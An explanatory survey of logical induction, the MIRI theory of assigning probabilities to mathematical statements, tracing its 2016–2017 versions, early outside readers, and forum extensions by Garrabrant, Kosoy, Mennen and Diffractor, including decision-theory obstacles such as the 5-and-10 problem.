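# Who extended logical induction after 2016, where they published, and who cites them

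## 2016 to 2017: the preprint, the conference paper and the first outside readers

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what the reasoner already accepts but has not yet worked out, such as the value of a remote digit of π. The theory treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A trader is a betting strategy that buys and sells these shares, and a logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk.

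Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote up the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They released the result in four versions between August 2016 and July 2017: an abridged version, a long preprint on arXiv, a report in a complexity-theory series and a conference paper. The versions differ in length, how much they prove and who checked them.

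Later work that builds on the theory or explains it (its follow-ups) can do so in several ways. An extension proves something new about logical inductors or changes their definition. An application uses them to treat another problem, such as decision theory, and an exposition explains the 2016 result without adding to it. Many of the authors had ties to MIRI, which employed some of them as staff when their work appeared. Affiliates were people whom MIRI paid, funded or listed as associates at the time without employing them, and outsiders had no documented tie to it.

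### Four forms of one result

The earliest dated text is a draft of the abridged version of *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from 6 August 2016. It gives the main algorithm, proves only a handful of its properties, and refers readers to a longer paper, not yet public at the time, for the rest. Some definitions later changed. The draft treats the deductive process (the slow source of proved facts, such as a theorem prover) as a shrinking set of truth assignments not yet ruled out. In the 2017 conference paper, the process is a growing list of proved sentences, and a trader waits for a theorem to appear in it.

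The long preprint followed on 12 September 2016. Soares announced it in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), where he warned that a work this large undoubtedly still had bugs and gave an address for errata. He added that MIRI's own copy would generally be more up to date than arXiv's. The arXiv copy went through five versions, the last in December 2020, so it is safest to give the version when citing a theorem by number. Nine days after the first posting, Garrabrant and colleagues also posted the work, with the same title and abstract, to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), a report series that complexity theorists read.

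The conference paper came out in July 2017 in the proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), held that month in Liverpool. The page *Scott Garrabrant* in the computer-science bibliography dblp lists the preprint, the ECCC report and the TARK paper separately. As of its last update in January 2025, it listed no journal version of the result. The only journal article it lists for Garrabrant is about counting linear extensions, a problem in combinatorics.

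### What the conference paper kept

At TARK the work had a new title, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, which was probably more informative to that audience than the old one. Logical omniscience is the assumption, built into ordinary probability theory, that a reasoner believes every consequence of their beliefs. Joseph Halpern of Cornell, who chaired the conference, had written about reasoners who are not logically omniscient since the 1980s, and the paper's bibliography lists three of his works.

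The paper takes up 15 pages of the proceedings (221 to 235), compared with about 130 for the preprint. Fifteen pages was not unusual for the volume. The two opening papers run to 9 and 18 pages in dblp's *16th TARK 2017* (2017). But cutting the work to roughly a ninth of its length forced the five authors to choose what to emphasize, and the abstracts show that they chose the criterion over the algorithm. The preprint's abstract begins with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, while the TARK abstract begins with the criterion, the rule that no efficient trader with limited risk may make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices. An algorithm is one way to meet that rule, and the TARK discussion section refers readers to the preprint for the algorithm itself.

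The TARK paper still states much of the preprint's theory, including the theorem that a logical inductor comes to believe patterns of provable sentences before anyone proves them, two theorems about predicting whether programs halt, and the results on a reasoner's beliefs about its own present and future beliefs. The preprint's abstract includes the example that many readers remember, a probability of about 10 percent for each possible value of a remote digit of π, but the TARK abstract omits it.

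The paper cuts more from the proofs. It gives only a few lines of proof sketch for the theorem on provable patterns. If the prices of the theorems stayed too far below one dollar, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. Its profits would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. A full proof must also show that this trader runs in polynomial time, that its purchases vary continuously with the price and that its losses stay bounded however long the wait. The paper explains the theorems on halting, self-knowledge and self-trust in words but does not prove them.

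The paper describes several limitations of the theory. The known algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and cannot select what to reason about. Its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The paper also leaves open whether logical inductors reason well about impossible suppositions or make proper use of old evidence.

### What the referees could check

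The conference's call for papers, PlanetKR's *CFP TARK 2017*, set 12 April 2017 as the deadline for extended abstracts and 20 May for decisions. Reviewing was not double-blind, according to *News and Events* from ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam, so authors could put their names on their submissions. TARK brings together work in artificial intelligence, cryptography, distributed computing, economics, linguistics, philosophy and psychology.

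The reviewers accepted a short paper that defines the criterion, states selected theorems and sketches some of the arguments. Their acceptance is evidence that specialists in reasoning about knowledge found the definition sound and the results interesting, but it is weak evidence that anyone on the committee worked through the long proofs. A referee may have consulted the preprint, which had been public for seven months, but the committee was deciding on the submission. No referee could have seen the final arXiv version, which came more than three years later. This doesn't make the proofs doubtful, but confidence in them has to come from people who have used them since, and from whatever errors readers reported to MIRI.

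Later authors still have practical reasons to cite the preprint. It contains the full definitions, the algorithm and the proofs, and anyone who wants to extend a theorem needs its proof to see which assumptions it uses. The preprint was public ten months before the conference paper, and its title is the name of the theory. MIRI's page for the work, where Garrabrant and colleagues call it a preprint, links to the full paper, the abridged paper, the arXiv copy and a blog post, but not to the TARK paper. An author who prefers refereed sources could cite the conference paper for the criterion, but would need the preprint for most of what follows from it.

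### The first readers outside MIRI

A week after the preprint appeared, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan explained it at the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) began with the stricter rule that probabilities should always respect every logical relation, showed why no reasoner with limited time can follow it, and presented the new criterion as a weaker substitute. He hoped that it might one day explain the informal probabilistic arguments that number theorists use, such as those suggesting that there are no Fermat primes beyond the known ones. When a reader asked how the algorithm works, Oscar Cunningham replied that it combines all the efficient traders into one super-trader, then uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the super-trader would not trade.

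The best exchange under the post was about analogy. David Corfield, who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, thought the theory missed what interested him most, which was how mathematicians come to trust a conjecture because it resembles something already proved, often years before anyone finds the common ground. He also noted that the algorithm cannot direct its effort at a chosen conjecture. Mike Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies at all. Benson-Tilsen answered that it could, in one precise sense. If a fast program can write out two sequences of hard statements, and corresponding statements are usually both true or both false, the inductor will learn to give each statement a probability close to its partner's, except where it can make a better estimate.

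Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies come as two neat lists with matching entries. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and argued more generally that if a mathematician's good guesses come from some fast procedure, a trader can run that procedure, so the inductor's prices must eventually become at least as accurate as the guesses. The argument is valid but gives Corfield little of what he wanted, because it doesn't identify the procedure. Yuan made a similar distinction, assigning the habits of human mathematicians to cognitive science and the standard for an ideal but limited reasoner to the new theory.

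Corfield also raised the problem of old evidence, which is that by the usual rule a theory gains no support from explaining a fact that everyone already knew. In his example, someone is 50 percent sure of a formula for the surface area of a truncated cone, then learns that it gives the already known area of a flat ring, which is a special case. If the probability that the formula is wrong but still passes this check is 10 percent, confidence rises to 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 83 percent. Yuan agreed that the puzzle comes from assuming logical omniscience. The TARK paper still listed old evidence among its open questions the following summer.

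Two better-known mathematicians pointed to other work. Terence Tao mentioned Boaz Barak's proposal for a Bayesian version of complexity theory, and John Baez recommended what economists had written on bounded rationality, the study of decision makers for whom thinking takes time and effort. Soares replied to Baez with a reading list on games between limited agents, choosing what to compute, and decision theory. He also asked which directions Baez would be excited to see, but the thread ends without an answer.

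In October 2016, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote a paragraph about the preprint in *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on his widely read blog (Aaronson 2016). He called it "a major 130-page paper" and said that it directly addressed a question his commenters kept raising, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. He said that he could not do it justice in a paragraph, but hoped that mathematicians, logicians, computer scientists and economists would give it the attention it deserved. Aaronson was not entirely an outside reader, since he is thanked in the TARK acknowledgements for comments and discussions.

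The paragraph appeared in a post that also discussed the American presidential election, which drew more comment. Of the 81 responses, five discuss the paper, and five more are automatic notices of links from MIRI's posts or copies of them. The most substantial response is an objection from Matt Leifer, who held that the paper solves a pseudo-problem. According to the classical argument for probability theory, a rational person never accepts a bet that is certain to lose. Leifer read this as covering only bets that the person *believes* are certain to lose. On that reading, a mathematician can bet on the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational, and no theory of logical uncertainty is needed to justify the bet.

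Benson-Tilsen replied that the philosopher Ian Hacking had suggested something similar in 1967, and that Ellery Eells had since found it too weak. Hacking's version penalises a reasoner only for clashing with facts he already knows, so he has no incentive to find out more. The new criterion penalises him for any pattern that an efficient bettor could exploit repeatedly, whether or not he has noticed it. This seems right as a defence of the criterion's usefulness, but it does not quite answer Leifer's claim about rationality, since a person might be perfectly rational by his own standards and still lose money to someone who calculates faster. Benson-Tilsen granted part of the point when he wrote that the criterion did not seem particularly Bayesian and that its philosophical interpretation was still being researched.

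A talk at the University of Cambridge followed on 21 February 2018, in a seminar series on safe AI at the engineering department. In the abstract for *Logical Induction*, Garriga Alonso (2018) said he would cover the main properties, the construction and the implications for value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. He took the list of properties almost word for word from the preprint, as he acknowledged. He cited the preprint and the abridged version but not the TARK paper, although the Liverpool conference had taken place seven months earlier.

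All three were expositions, with no new theorem or plan for one, and two of them drew real criticism. The blog discussions also don't appear to have brought Garrabrant new collaborators. Apart from his fellow authors, dblp lists none of the people named here from the two threads among his coauthors. This is a narrow test, because it covers only one author's list and somebody may have worked on the subject alone. Still, the friendly reception in two prominent places does not seem to have drawn established mathematicians into the research.

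### How an outsider joined the staff

Garrabrant had once been an outside reader himself. According to his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he was working on probabilities for logical statements in 2013 with no connection to MIRI. That December he described his proposal to Abram Demski, who he thought was just a smart person at his local meetup for Less Wrong, a web forum on rationality. Demski was almost the only other person attempting the same thing, and he had a better proposal.

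In April 2014 the two started a MIRIx group, a local study group of the kind MIRI encouraged, though Garrabrant had not yet contacted the institute. He and Demski visited it in August. Soon afterwards he set the group the problem of finding an algorithm that gives the right odds on statements whose truth looks random to any fast program, such as the claim that a particular enormous number begins with a 1. He called this the Benford test. After the group had failed for about six months, Garrabrant found an ugly solution in March 2015. He asked MIRI for a summer job so that he could write it up, and became a contractor instead. He attended his first MIRI workshop in May and its summer fellows programme in July, and was working there full time by December.

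Garrabrant had the central idea two months later, on a walk to the office. He realized that a reasoner would both pass the Benford test and be consistent in the limit, which had looked like separate goals, if no gambler with finite starting wealth could win without bound against its probabilities. The same day, he and Taylor proved that such probabilities exist, provided the gamblers' bets vary continuously with the prices. MIRI's staff completed the theory, which two hobbyists had begun at a meetup.

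In a small field, hiring of this kind raises the share of papers written by MIRI staff even if no outsider has lost interest. Suppose ten people each write one follow-up a year, and five of them work at MIRI, so the staff share is 50 percent. If MIRI hires two of the outsiders, the share rises to 70 percent, though the same ten people are writing the same ten papers. If the two recruits, now paid to do research full time, write two papers a year each, the total rises to twelve and the staff share to 75 percent. Likewise, when a researcher leaves MIRI and keeps working on the subject, the staff share falls even though no newcomer has arrived.

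Garrabrant's case shows that MIRI hired outside researchers, but not how often it did so after September 2016, the period that matters for the follow-ups. Recruitment also can't explain a low total, because if outside interest were strong, new people would replace those MIRI hired and the staff share would fall again. The Benford paper of October 2015 had six authors. Four of them, Siddharth Bhaskar, Joanna Garrabrant, George Koleszarik and Evan Lloyd, do not appear among Garrabrant's coauthors in dblp after 2016, but Demski does.

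The number of outsiders who first publish on the subject each year would measure outside interest better than the staff share does, but it can also miss people. Garrabrant had been a contractor for seven months when the Benford paper appeared, so a count restricted to indexed papers would record him first as an affiliate and then as staff. Only his earlier forum posts, from 2013 and 2014, show that he began as an outsider.

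## 2016 to 2018: the first extensions, on MIRI's own research forum

The first mathematical work building on the preprint also appeared on a forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF), which MIRI had launched in March 2015. Garrabrant posted an open question there on 20 September 2016, eight days after the preprint came out. Over the next eleven months he, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Mennen worked out some of what logical inductors can and cannot do. A logical inductor is any sequence of daily prices for logical sentences that meets the preprint's criterion.

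### The forum and its readers

MIRI opened the forum for discussion of the problems in its technical agenda. In the welcome post, Patrick LaVictoire described its subject as value alignment and said that MIRI wanted foundations that would still hold for a machine more inventive than its developers and able to modify itself. A separate site was also practical, because academics who came to Less Wrong for the decision theory had wondered why people there were also discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

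The moderators kept the forum's scope narrow and could close discussions that strayed from it. An early version of the rules excluded anything that could not yet be usefully treated with mathematics. Readers on Less Wrong objected that this would shut out the work of turning vague ideas into formal ones, and the organizers excluded "non-technical philosophizing" instead. The list of welcome topics did not include general advances in machine learning, and one reader refused to take part because they thought this made the forum an ivory tower.

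The forum had run privately for several months before the launch. MIRI's notice listed eight articles from that time by six authors, two of whom, Soares and Benson-Tilsen, later co-wrote the preprint. The notice also directed newcomers to instructions for contributing. But a site with these rules mostly attracts people who already work on MIRI's problems, so a low number of outside authors there is weak evidence about interest elsewhere.

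The AI Alignment Forum replaced the IAFF in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*. The old IAFF posts now appear on the Alignment Forum and Less Wrong under their original dates. Some names were lost in the move. One of the more capable commenters of 2016 now appears only as "IAFF-User-184" and so can't be coded as staff or outsider.

### Predicting one's own limit

A logical inductor changes its prices every day, but the price of each sentence converges to a limit. The preprint's self-trust results cover the inductor's estimates of its own prices on a later day that it can compute. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked whether similar results could hold for the limits, which are not computable in general.

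Here $P_n(\phi)$ is the price of a sentence $\phi$ on day $n$, and $P_\infty(\phi)$ is the limit of those prices. Garrabrant wanted an inductor over Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with two properties. First, PA should prove that $P_\infty(\phi)$ exists and lies between 0 and 1. Second, the inductor's day-$n$ expected value for $P_\infty(\phi)$ should approach $P_n(\phi)$ as $n$ grows.

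The proof of convergence assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Garrabrant considered fixing this by adding a rule that sets every price to 0 forever if a contradiction turns up. The rule never takes effect, because PA is consistent, but it lets PA prove that a limit exists in either case. The fix then fails the second test. The price of a trivially true sentence rises to 1, but the inductor's expectation for the limit tends to the probability it gives to PA's consistency, since the limit is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. If that probability were 0.9, the price would be nearly 1 while the inductor's expectation for its limit would be about 0.9.

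Garrabrant suggested, as a better starting point, a deductive process that accepts a sentence only if it is propositionally consistent with those already accepted. PA could then prove that the algorithm is a logical inductor over some consistent theory, without knowing whether that theory is PA. IAFF-User-184 tried a version in which the process continues with arbitrary consistent sentences once it meets a contradiction. The argument needed PA to prove, for all but finitely many days, that the price is already close to its limit. The commenter later marked that step as false and reported that a modified proof worked only for PA together with the claim that PA is inconsistent. The gap is probably that PA can prove that such a day exists but cannot prove this of any particular day.

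The same commenter had more success with a related claim, that supposing PA is consistent makes no difference, in the long run, to the inductor's forecast of its own price on any later day that it can compute. The commenter sketched a proof and remarked that it may need "some extra epsilons". The thread ends there, without the inductor that Garrabrant had asked for. The post itself establishes a small negative result, that the obvious patch fails, and a count of "extensions" could reasonably include or exclude it. Its author is easier to classify, since Garrabrant was on MIRI's staff throughout this period.

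### Averaging two inductors

A week later, Garrabrant (2016) showed in *The set of logical inductors is not convex* that the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is not always a logical inductor. This answered a question from Sam Eisenstat, which also covered weighted averages with rational weights. A positive answer would have provided a convenient way to combine two good reasoners.

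His proof uses sentences that refer to their own prices. Take any logical inductor $P$, and let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "$P_n(\phi_n) < 1/2$". If the price stayed well below 1/2, these sentences would be true, and a trader could keep buying them at a profit. If it stayed well above 1/2, they would be false, and a trader could keep selling them at a profit. So $P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1/2.

Let $f(n)$ be the time it takes to compute $P_n(\phi_n)$, and let $P'$ be a second inductor that no trader with running time polynomial in $f(n)$ can exploit. This class of traders is larger than the criterion requires, so $P'$ is a logical inductor. Traders in this class have time to compute the first inductor's price and infer from it whether $\phi_n$ is true. The price $P'_n(\phi_n)$ therefore tends to 1 when the sentence is true and to 0 when it is false.

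The average of the two prices is then close to 3/4 for the true sentences and 1/4 for the false ones. This average reveals the stronger inductor's conclusion but moves only half as far as it should, so a fast trader can exploit it without knowing anything about $\phi_n$. The trader buys when the price is near 3/4, sells when it is near 1/4, waits for a proof to settle the sentence, and starts again, earning about a quarter of a dollar each time.

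In a comment on the post, Eisenstat asked whether the set of limits is convex, even though the set of inductors is not. A reply in the thread, which credits a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis, showed that it is not. Every inductor is a computer program, so there are only countably many limits, but two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages. The reply left open whether averages with rational or computable weights are always limits. Another commenter thought that if inductors can trade on each other's prices, their average might also be an inductor. This is plausible because the counterexample depends on one inductor being much stronger than the other, but nobody in the thread proved it.

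The limits are few but well spread out, which is easiest to see with universal inductors, a variant Garrabrant introduced in 2016 whose sentences concern the bits of an infinite string. For any probability distribution over such strings, any finite list of continuous quantities and any margin of error, some universal inductor has a limit that gives each quantity its expected value under that distribution, to within that margin. The construction adds one trader with a much larger budget than the rest, who buys whenever a chosen price falls below its target and sells whenever it rises above. The limits leave gaps under stricter measures of distance. If no program could converge on a string even by revising its guesses forever, every limit gives that exact string probability 0.

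### Logical induction without logic

Kosoy (2017) argues in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, posted on 18 January, that little in the construction depends on assigning prices to logical sentences. She instead assigned prices to events in a compact Polish space. Such spaces include the space of infinite sequences of observations, the space of infinite sequences of real numbers between 0 and 1, and the space of consistent assignments of truth values to sentences.

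The market on day $n$ is now a probability measure $\mu_n$ on the space. A shrinking sequence of closed sets, each containing the outcomes still possible, replaces the deductive process, much as in the August 2016 draft of the abridged paper. A trader picks a portfolio based on past prices, and the portfolio must vary continuously with today's prices. The portfolio costs its expected value under $\mu_n$, and its final value depends on the true outcome.

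The proof follows the preprint's in four steps. First, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that for any trading strategy there is a measure under which the portfolio's expected value equals the most it could be worth in any outcome. The trader pays this expected value for the portfolio, so it cannot come out ahead. Second, Kosoy scales down each trader's bets so that it can never lose more than a budget $b$. Third, she adds up all the traders, at all budgets, with weights small enough to keep the total possible loss finite. Fourth, she sets prices each day so that this combined trader never profits.

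So no single trader can win without limit. Suppose a trader has a weight of 1/100 in the mixture and all the others together can lose at most 2 dollars. The combined trader never makes a profit, so one hundredth of this trader's winnings cannot exceed 2 dollars, and its winnings cannot exceed 200 dollars (ignoring the finitely many days before it joins the mixture).

Kosoy listed three advantages over the original. The new version covers quantities other than truth values, it treats probabilities and expected values alike where the preprint has to construct expected values separately, and she thought the language more natural for uses outside logic. She also acknowledged that the post ignores "all computational considerations". That is a large omission, since the original theory was about a reasoner with limited time. Without those considerations, the result is a general theorem about markets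 and bettors.

### How the forum result became a paper

Four months later, Kosoy (2017) used the same machinery to prove a new theorem in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, posted on arXiv. She considered a forecaster who sees an endless sequence of observations and has a list of hypotheses, each of which describes only part of how the sequence behaves. In her simplest example, every second bit in a string repeats the one before it, and the rest follow no known rule. An ordinary Bayesian needs a hypothesis about the whole string. Kosoy wanted a forecaster that learns the repetition regardless of how the other bits behave.

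Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability measures, and the environment satisfies the model if its true measure belongs to the set. Another of her examples has three possible observations, each with probability at least 0.1 at every step. This fits any process seen through a faulty sensor that reports a uniformly random value 30 percent of the time. The main theorem is that for any countable list of such models, there is a single forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the environment satisfies. The predictions converge in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric (earth mover's distance), which is a weaker form of convergence than Bayesians get when their hypotheses are complete.

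To prove the theorem, Kosoy gives each model its own gamblers. When the forecast lies outside the model's convex set, a separation theorem supplies a bet with a positive expected payoff for any environment inside the set. To protect its budget, a gambler places such a bet only when its earlier bets are nearly settled. If the forecasts stayed away from a true model, a gambler would make an infinite profit with probability 1. The forecaster's prices rule that out, so the forecasts must converge.

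| | Original theory | Kosoy, forum post | Kosoy, paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with prices | Logical sentences | Events in a compact Polish space | Events in an infinite sequence of observations |
| New information | Proved sentences | Shrinking closed sets | Random observations |
| Opponents | Traders that run in polynomial time | Any countable family of traders | Any countable family of gamblers |
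| Limits on computing | Central | Ignored | Not analysed |
| Main result | Inductors exist and have many good properties | A market exists that no trader on the list can beat | Forecasts converge to every true model on the list |

The paper keeps the fixed-point argument, the budgets and the weighted sum of bettors. It adds the incomplete models, the gamblers that go with them and extra work to handle random observations. The market construction, which was the whole of the forum post, is now in the first appendix, and the paper uses the vocabulary of learning theory, with "forecaster" for market and "gambler" for trader. Kosoy credits an older, related method, the "defensive forecasting" of Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer (2005), which she had not mentioned on the forum. Their forecaster gives a single probability for the next binary observation, while hers gives a distribution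 over the whole future.

To turn the forum result into something academics could cite, Kosoy connected her repeating-bits example with an open problem that Marcus Hutter had published in 2009 and that people outside MIRI already recognised. She also placed the result among existing work and cited the TARK paper for the method. Her nine references include no forum posts, not even her own. The phrase "logical inductors" does not appear in the title, abstract or keywords, so someone searching those fields for follow-ups would miss the paper. Someone following citations of the TARK version would find it, but neither search would lead to the January post.

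Kosoy gave a MIRI email address in the paper and thanked MIRI for supporting the work. She was therefore not an outsider in May 2017, but either an employee or a researcher on a grant might have written that acknowledgement.

### Learning from a sensor

The original definition of a logical inductor requires a computable deductive process. Such an inductor can learn theorems, since a program can list them, but it cannot take in coin tosses or readings from the physical world. Mennen proposed a way around this restriction in *Logical Induction with incomputable sequences*, which GreaterWrong's list of posts tagged "Logical Induction" dates to 17 August 2017.

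In the preprint, traders do not receive the deductive process's output because they can compute it themselves. Mennen gave it to them directly, so on day $n$ a trader receives every sentence the process had produced by day $n-1$. Under his definition, a trader is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the sum of $n$ and the total length of those sentences. In his example, a sensor produces one bit a day, and the language gains a symbol $S$, with $S(n)$ true exactly when the $n$th bit is 1. On day $n$, the process adds either $S(n)$ or its negation to its output, along with anything it can deduce from the bits so far.

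Mennen said that the criterion and the algorithm both carry over naturally, though he did not write out the proof. Garrabrant had made a similar adjustment in passing in April, when he needed an inductor that could learn random bits. Mennen compared his proposal with Kosoy's work, which also allowed for unpredictable data but set computability aside and gave up predicting theorems. Mennen's version keeps computability and still predicts theorems, and it seems the better choice for anyone who wants one system of beliefs about mathematics and the world. The post has no comments, and Mennen lists no employer or funder in it, which would make him an outsider unless some other record ties him to MIRI.

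The tag misses some of what the forum's authors wrote. Between the preprint and the end of 2017, it covers only the two Garrabrant posts already described, a third by him on decision theory, and Kosoy's and Mennen's. It omits Garrabrant's post on universal inductors and *Logical inductor lemmas*, which gives preliminary results for a planned post on correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players of a game follow a shared signal that none of them gains by ignoring.

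### Two obstacles for decision theory

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant asked what happens when an agent uses a logical inductor to choose its actions, and found two problems that he expected to arise in other frameworks too. Readers have rated this post the highest of the five. It has 37 points on Less Wrong, while the others have between 4 and 6, though the totals include votes from long after 2017. Daniel Kokotajlo commented on it roughly six years after it appeared.

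He called the first "untaken actions are not observable". Suppose an agent must take either 5 or 10 dollars on day $n$, and let $A_n$ be the amount it takes. Its utility is $U_n = A_n/10$, so taking 10 is better. The agent uses the inductor to estimate the expected utility of each action, conditional on taking that action, and picks the action with the higher estimate. Ideally, it would learn to take the 10.

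Garrabrant showed that an agent using a logical inductor may keep taking 5 when it could take 10. In his example, one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets, which are void if the condition turns out false. The trader bets that utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes 5, and about 0 if it takes 10. The agent sees these prices and takes the 5. Since the bet about 5 was accurate and the absurd bet about 10 is void, the trader loses nothing and can do the same every day. The logical induction criterion permits this because no other trader can profit from a false price on something that never happens.

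Agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves were known to have the same problem. An agent that will take the 5 may be able to prove "if I take the 10, I get nothing", because a conditional with a false premise is true. In a comment, cousin_it noted that agents with unlimited power to find proofs can avoid the problem, so it might arise only in approximations of the ideal agent. Eisenstat agreed that this example can be fixed by making the inductor always respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to anything already proved. But he thought that harder cases, in which the agent has to generalize from experience because it cannot prove what its actions lead to, would need new ideas.

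William_S asked whether one could instead drain the bad trader's wealth by giving money to traders who bet that every action has some chance of occurring. Eisenstat replied that this would not work, because a void bet costs nothing. The agent has to actually take the 10 now and then, not just be expected to. He also conceded that the rich, hostile trader is a worst case, which researchers use because the ordinary behaviour of logical inductors is so hard to analyse. Garrabrant's construction therefore shows that the criterion allows the failure, but not how often a typical inductor would fail.

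One way to make the agent take the 10 now and then is exploration. The agent takes any action to which the inductor gives a probability below some small $\varepsilon$, and otherwise chooses as before. This agent does learn to take the 10, except on a fraction of days no larger than $\varepsilon$. The obvious drawback is that some actions are disastrous even once. Garrabrant thought a second drawback more serious, which is that an action taken in order to explore differs from the same action taken by choice, above all in how predictable it is. To show this he changed the utility to

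$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100 \cdot P_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}$$

The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10, but now gets far more if the inductor predicted that it would take the 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a smaller gain. An agent that nearly always takes the 5 earns about 0.105 a day, and one that nearly always takes the 10 earns about 0.010. But the prediction is fixed before the agent acts, and the inductor cannot foresee when the agent will explore. So whenever the agent compares the two actions, the 10 looks better by 0.005, and the agent settles on taking it, even though that earns less overall. Garrabrant expected the same mechanism to make such an agent defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, because defecting while exploring would always earn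 it more than cooperating.

He called the second obstacle "no updatelessness for computations". Here the predictor is a separate and much more powerful inductor, $Q$, that can foresee the agent's exploration, so the difficulty with Newcomb's problem goes away. The agent has one advantage, which is that it learns a random bit $b_n$, either 0 or 1, long before the predictor does. Its utility is

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + b_n \cdot 100 \cdot Q_n(A_n = 5 \mid b_n = 0)}{1000}$$

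When the bit is 1, the agent's reward depends mostly on the predictor's guess about what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0. By then the agent can't affect that guess, so it takes the 10. When the bit is 0, the large term vanishes and it takes the 10 again. It earns 0.010 either way. With a policy of taking the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1, it would have earned 0.005 on a 0 and about 0.110 on a 1, an average of 0.0575.

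Garrabrant admitted that the example looks contrived, but he thought the pattern was common. A poker player benefits from betting in ways that don't give away a good hand, which sometimes means playing a hand differently from how they would play it in isolation. Someone who keeps secrets may refuse to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide. Before the agent in the example learns the bit, it would gladly commit to taking the 5 on a 0, so it would prefer to be different. Garrabrant regarded this as a bad sign for any decision theory, because an agent that wants to replace its own way of deciding may well do so, and its designers would then understand its choices even less.

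Updateless decision theory handles such cases under ordinary uncertainty. The agent picks the policy that looks best according to its prior, the probabilities it held before it learned anything. A Bayesian can do this because its present beliefs are the prior plus the evidence. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its early prices come from a market that has had little time to compute, and its later prices depend on which traders have made money since. Garrabrant had hoped that universal inductors would supply the missing prior, but they did not work for this purpose, and he knew of no other way to combine updatelessness with logical uncertainty.

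## 2018 to 2021: work on the Alignment Forum and MIRI's limits on publication

Garrabrant's two obstacles were still open when the forum where he had posted them closed. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, launched its replacement on 29 October 2018 and gave the old forum, the IAFF, a few more weeks. According to the EA Forum, the Less Wrong developers had built the new site and announced a test version on 10 July. The new forum gave the subject a larger audience, but less than a month after the launch, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private.

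### Who could post and who could read

Only members could post directly on the Alignment Forum. It started with 50 to 100 members, mostly researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, or people who worked with them. Everyone else could write on Less Wrong, where any Alignment Forum member could promote a post or comment to the forum. Writers became candidates for membership if members often promoted their work and gave it enough votes.

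Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum also appeared automatically on Less Wrong, under the same account but with a separate reputation score. Anyone who read Less Wrong for other reasons might now come across a post about logical inductors. Several hundred researchers had written roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments on the Alignment Forum by its third anniversary, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, an updated guide to the site.

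*Welcome and FAQ* explains that the two sites share one database. The same post therefore has an address on each site, and a careless count of venues would include it twice. The address also doesn't show whether a member posted the text or promoted it from an outsider's page.

### *Embedded Agency*

On launch day, MIRI researchers Garrabrant and Demski began publishing *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated sequence about agents that are part of the world they reason about. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that such agents have no crisp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, have to reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work at cross purposes.

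An agent smaller than its world cannot be logically omniscient, so MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) puts logical uncertainty under "embedded world-models", the problem of how an agent can represent a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant use logical induction as an example of a standard that a limited agent could meet, because it requires consistency only in the long run. Their sequence contains no new theorem about inductors, so it counts as exposition, but it gave many readers their first reason to care about the theory.

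### Choosing without exploring

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (Diffractor, 2018) contained the first new mathematics of the period. It appeared on 27 September 2018, while the forum was still in beta. It dealt with the problem of untaken actions and revived a method from late 2016 that its inventors had set aside.

The agent begins with a finite list of theories about its situation, which Diffractor calls embedders. Each embedder is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff, possibly a random one. On each turn the agent plugs itself into every embedder and discards those whose predicted payoff differs from the payoff it expects in reality by more than a tolerance that shrinks towards zero over time. For each remaining embedder, it estimates the payoff it would get there by always copying the most promising strategy on a second finite list. It then chooses the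 embedder with the highest estimate and uses the strategy that looks most promising in that embedder. A logical inductor supplies all the estimates.

In Garrabrant's 5-and-10 example, void bets could keep the agent from ever taking the 10. The new agent doesn't depend on such bets. It uses the embedder's output for the strategy "always take the 10" and can check that output without ever taking the 10, so it doesn't need to explore. Diffractor also expected the new agent to do well in a version of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, where agents that explore learn to take the smaller gain and so miss the larger one.

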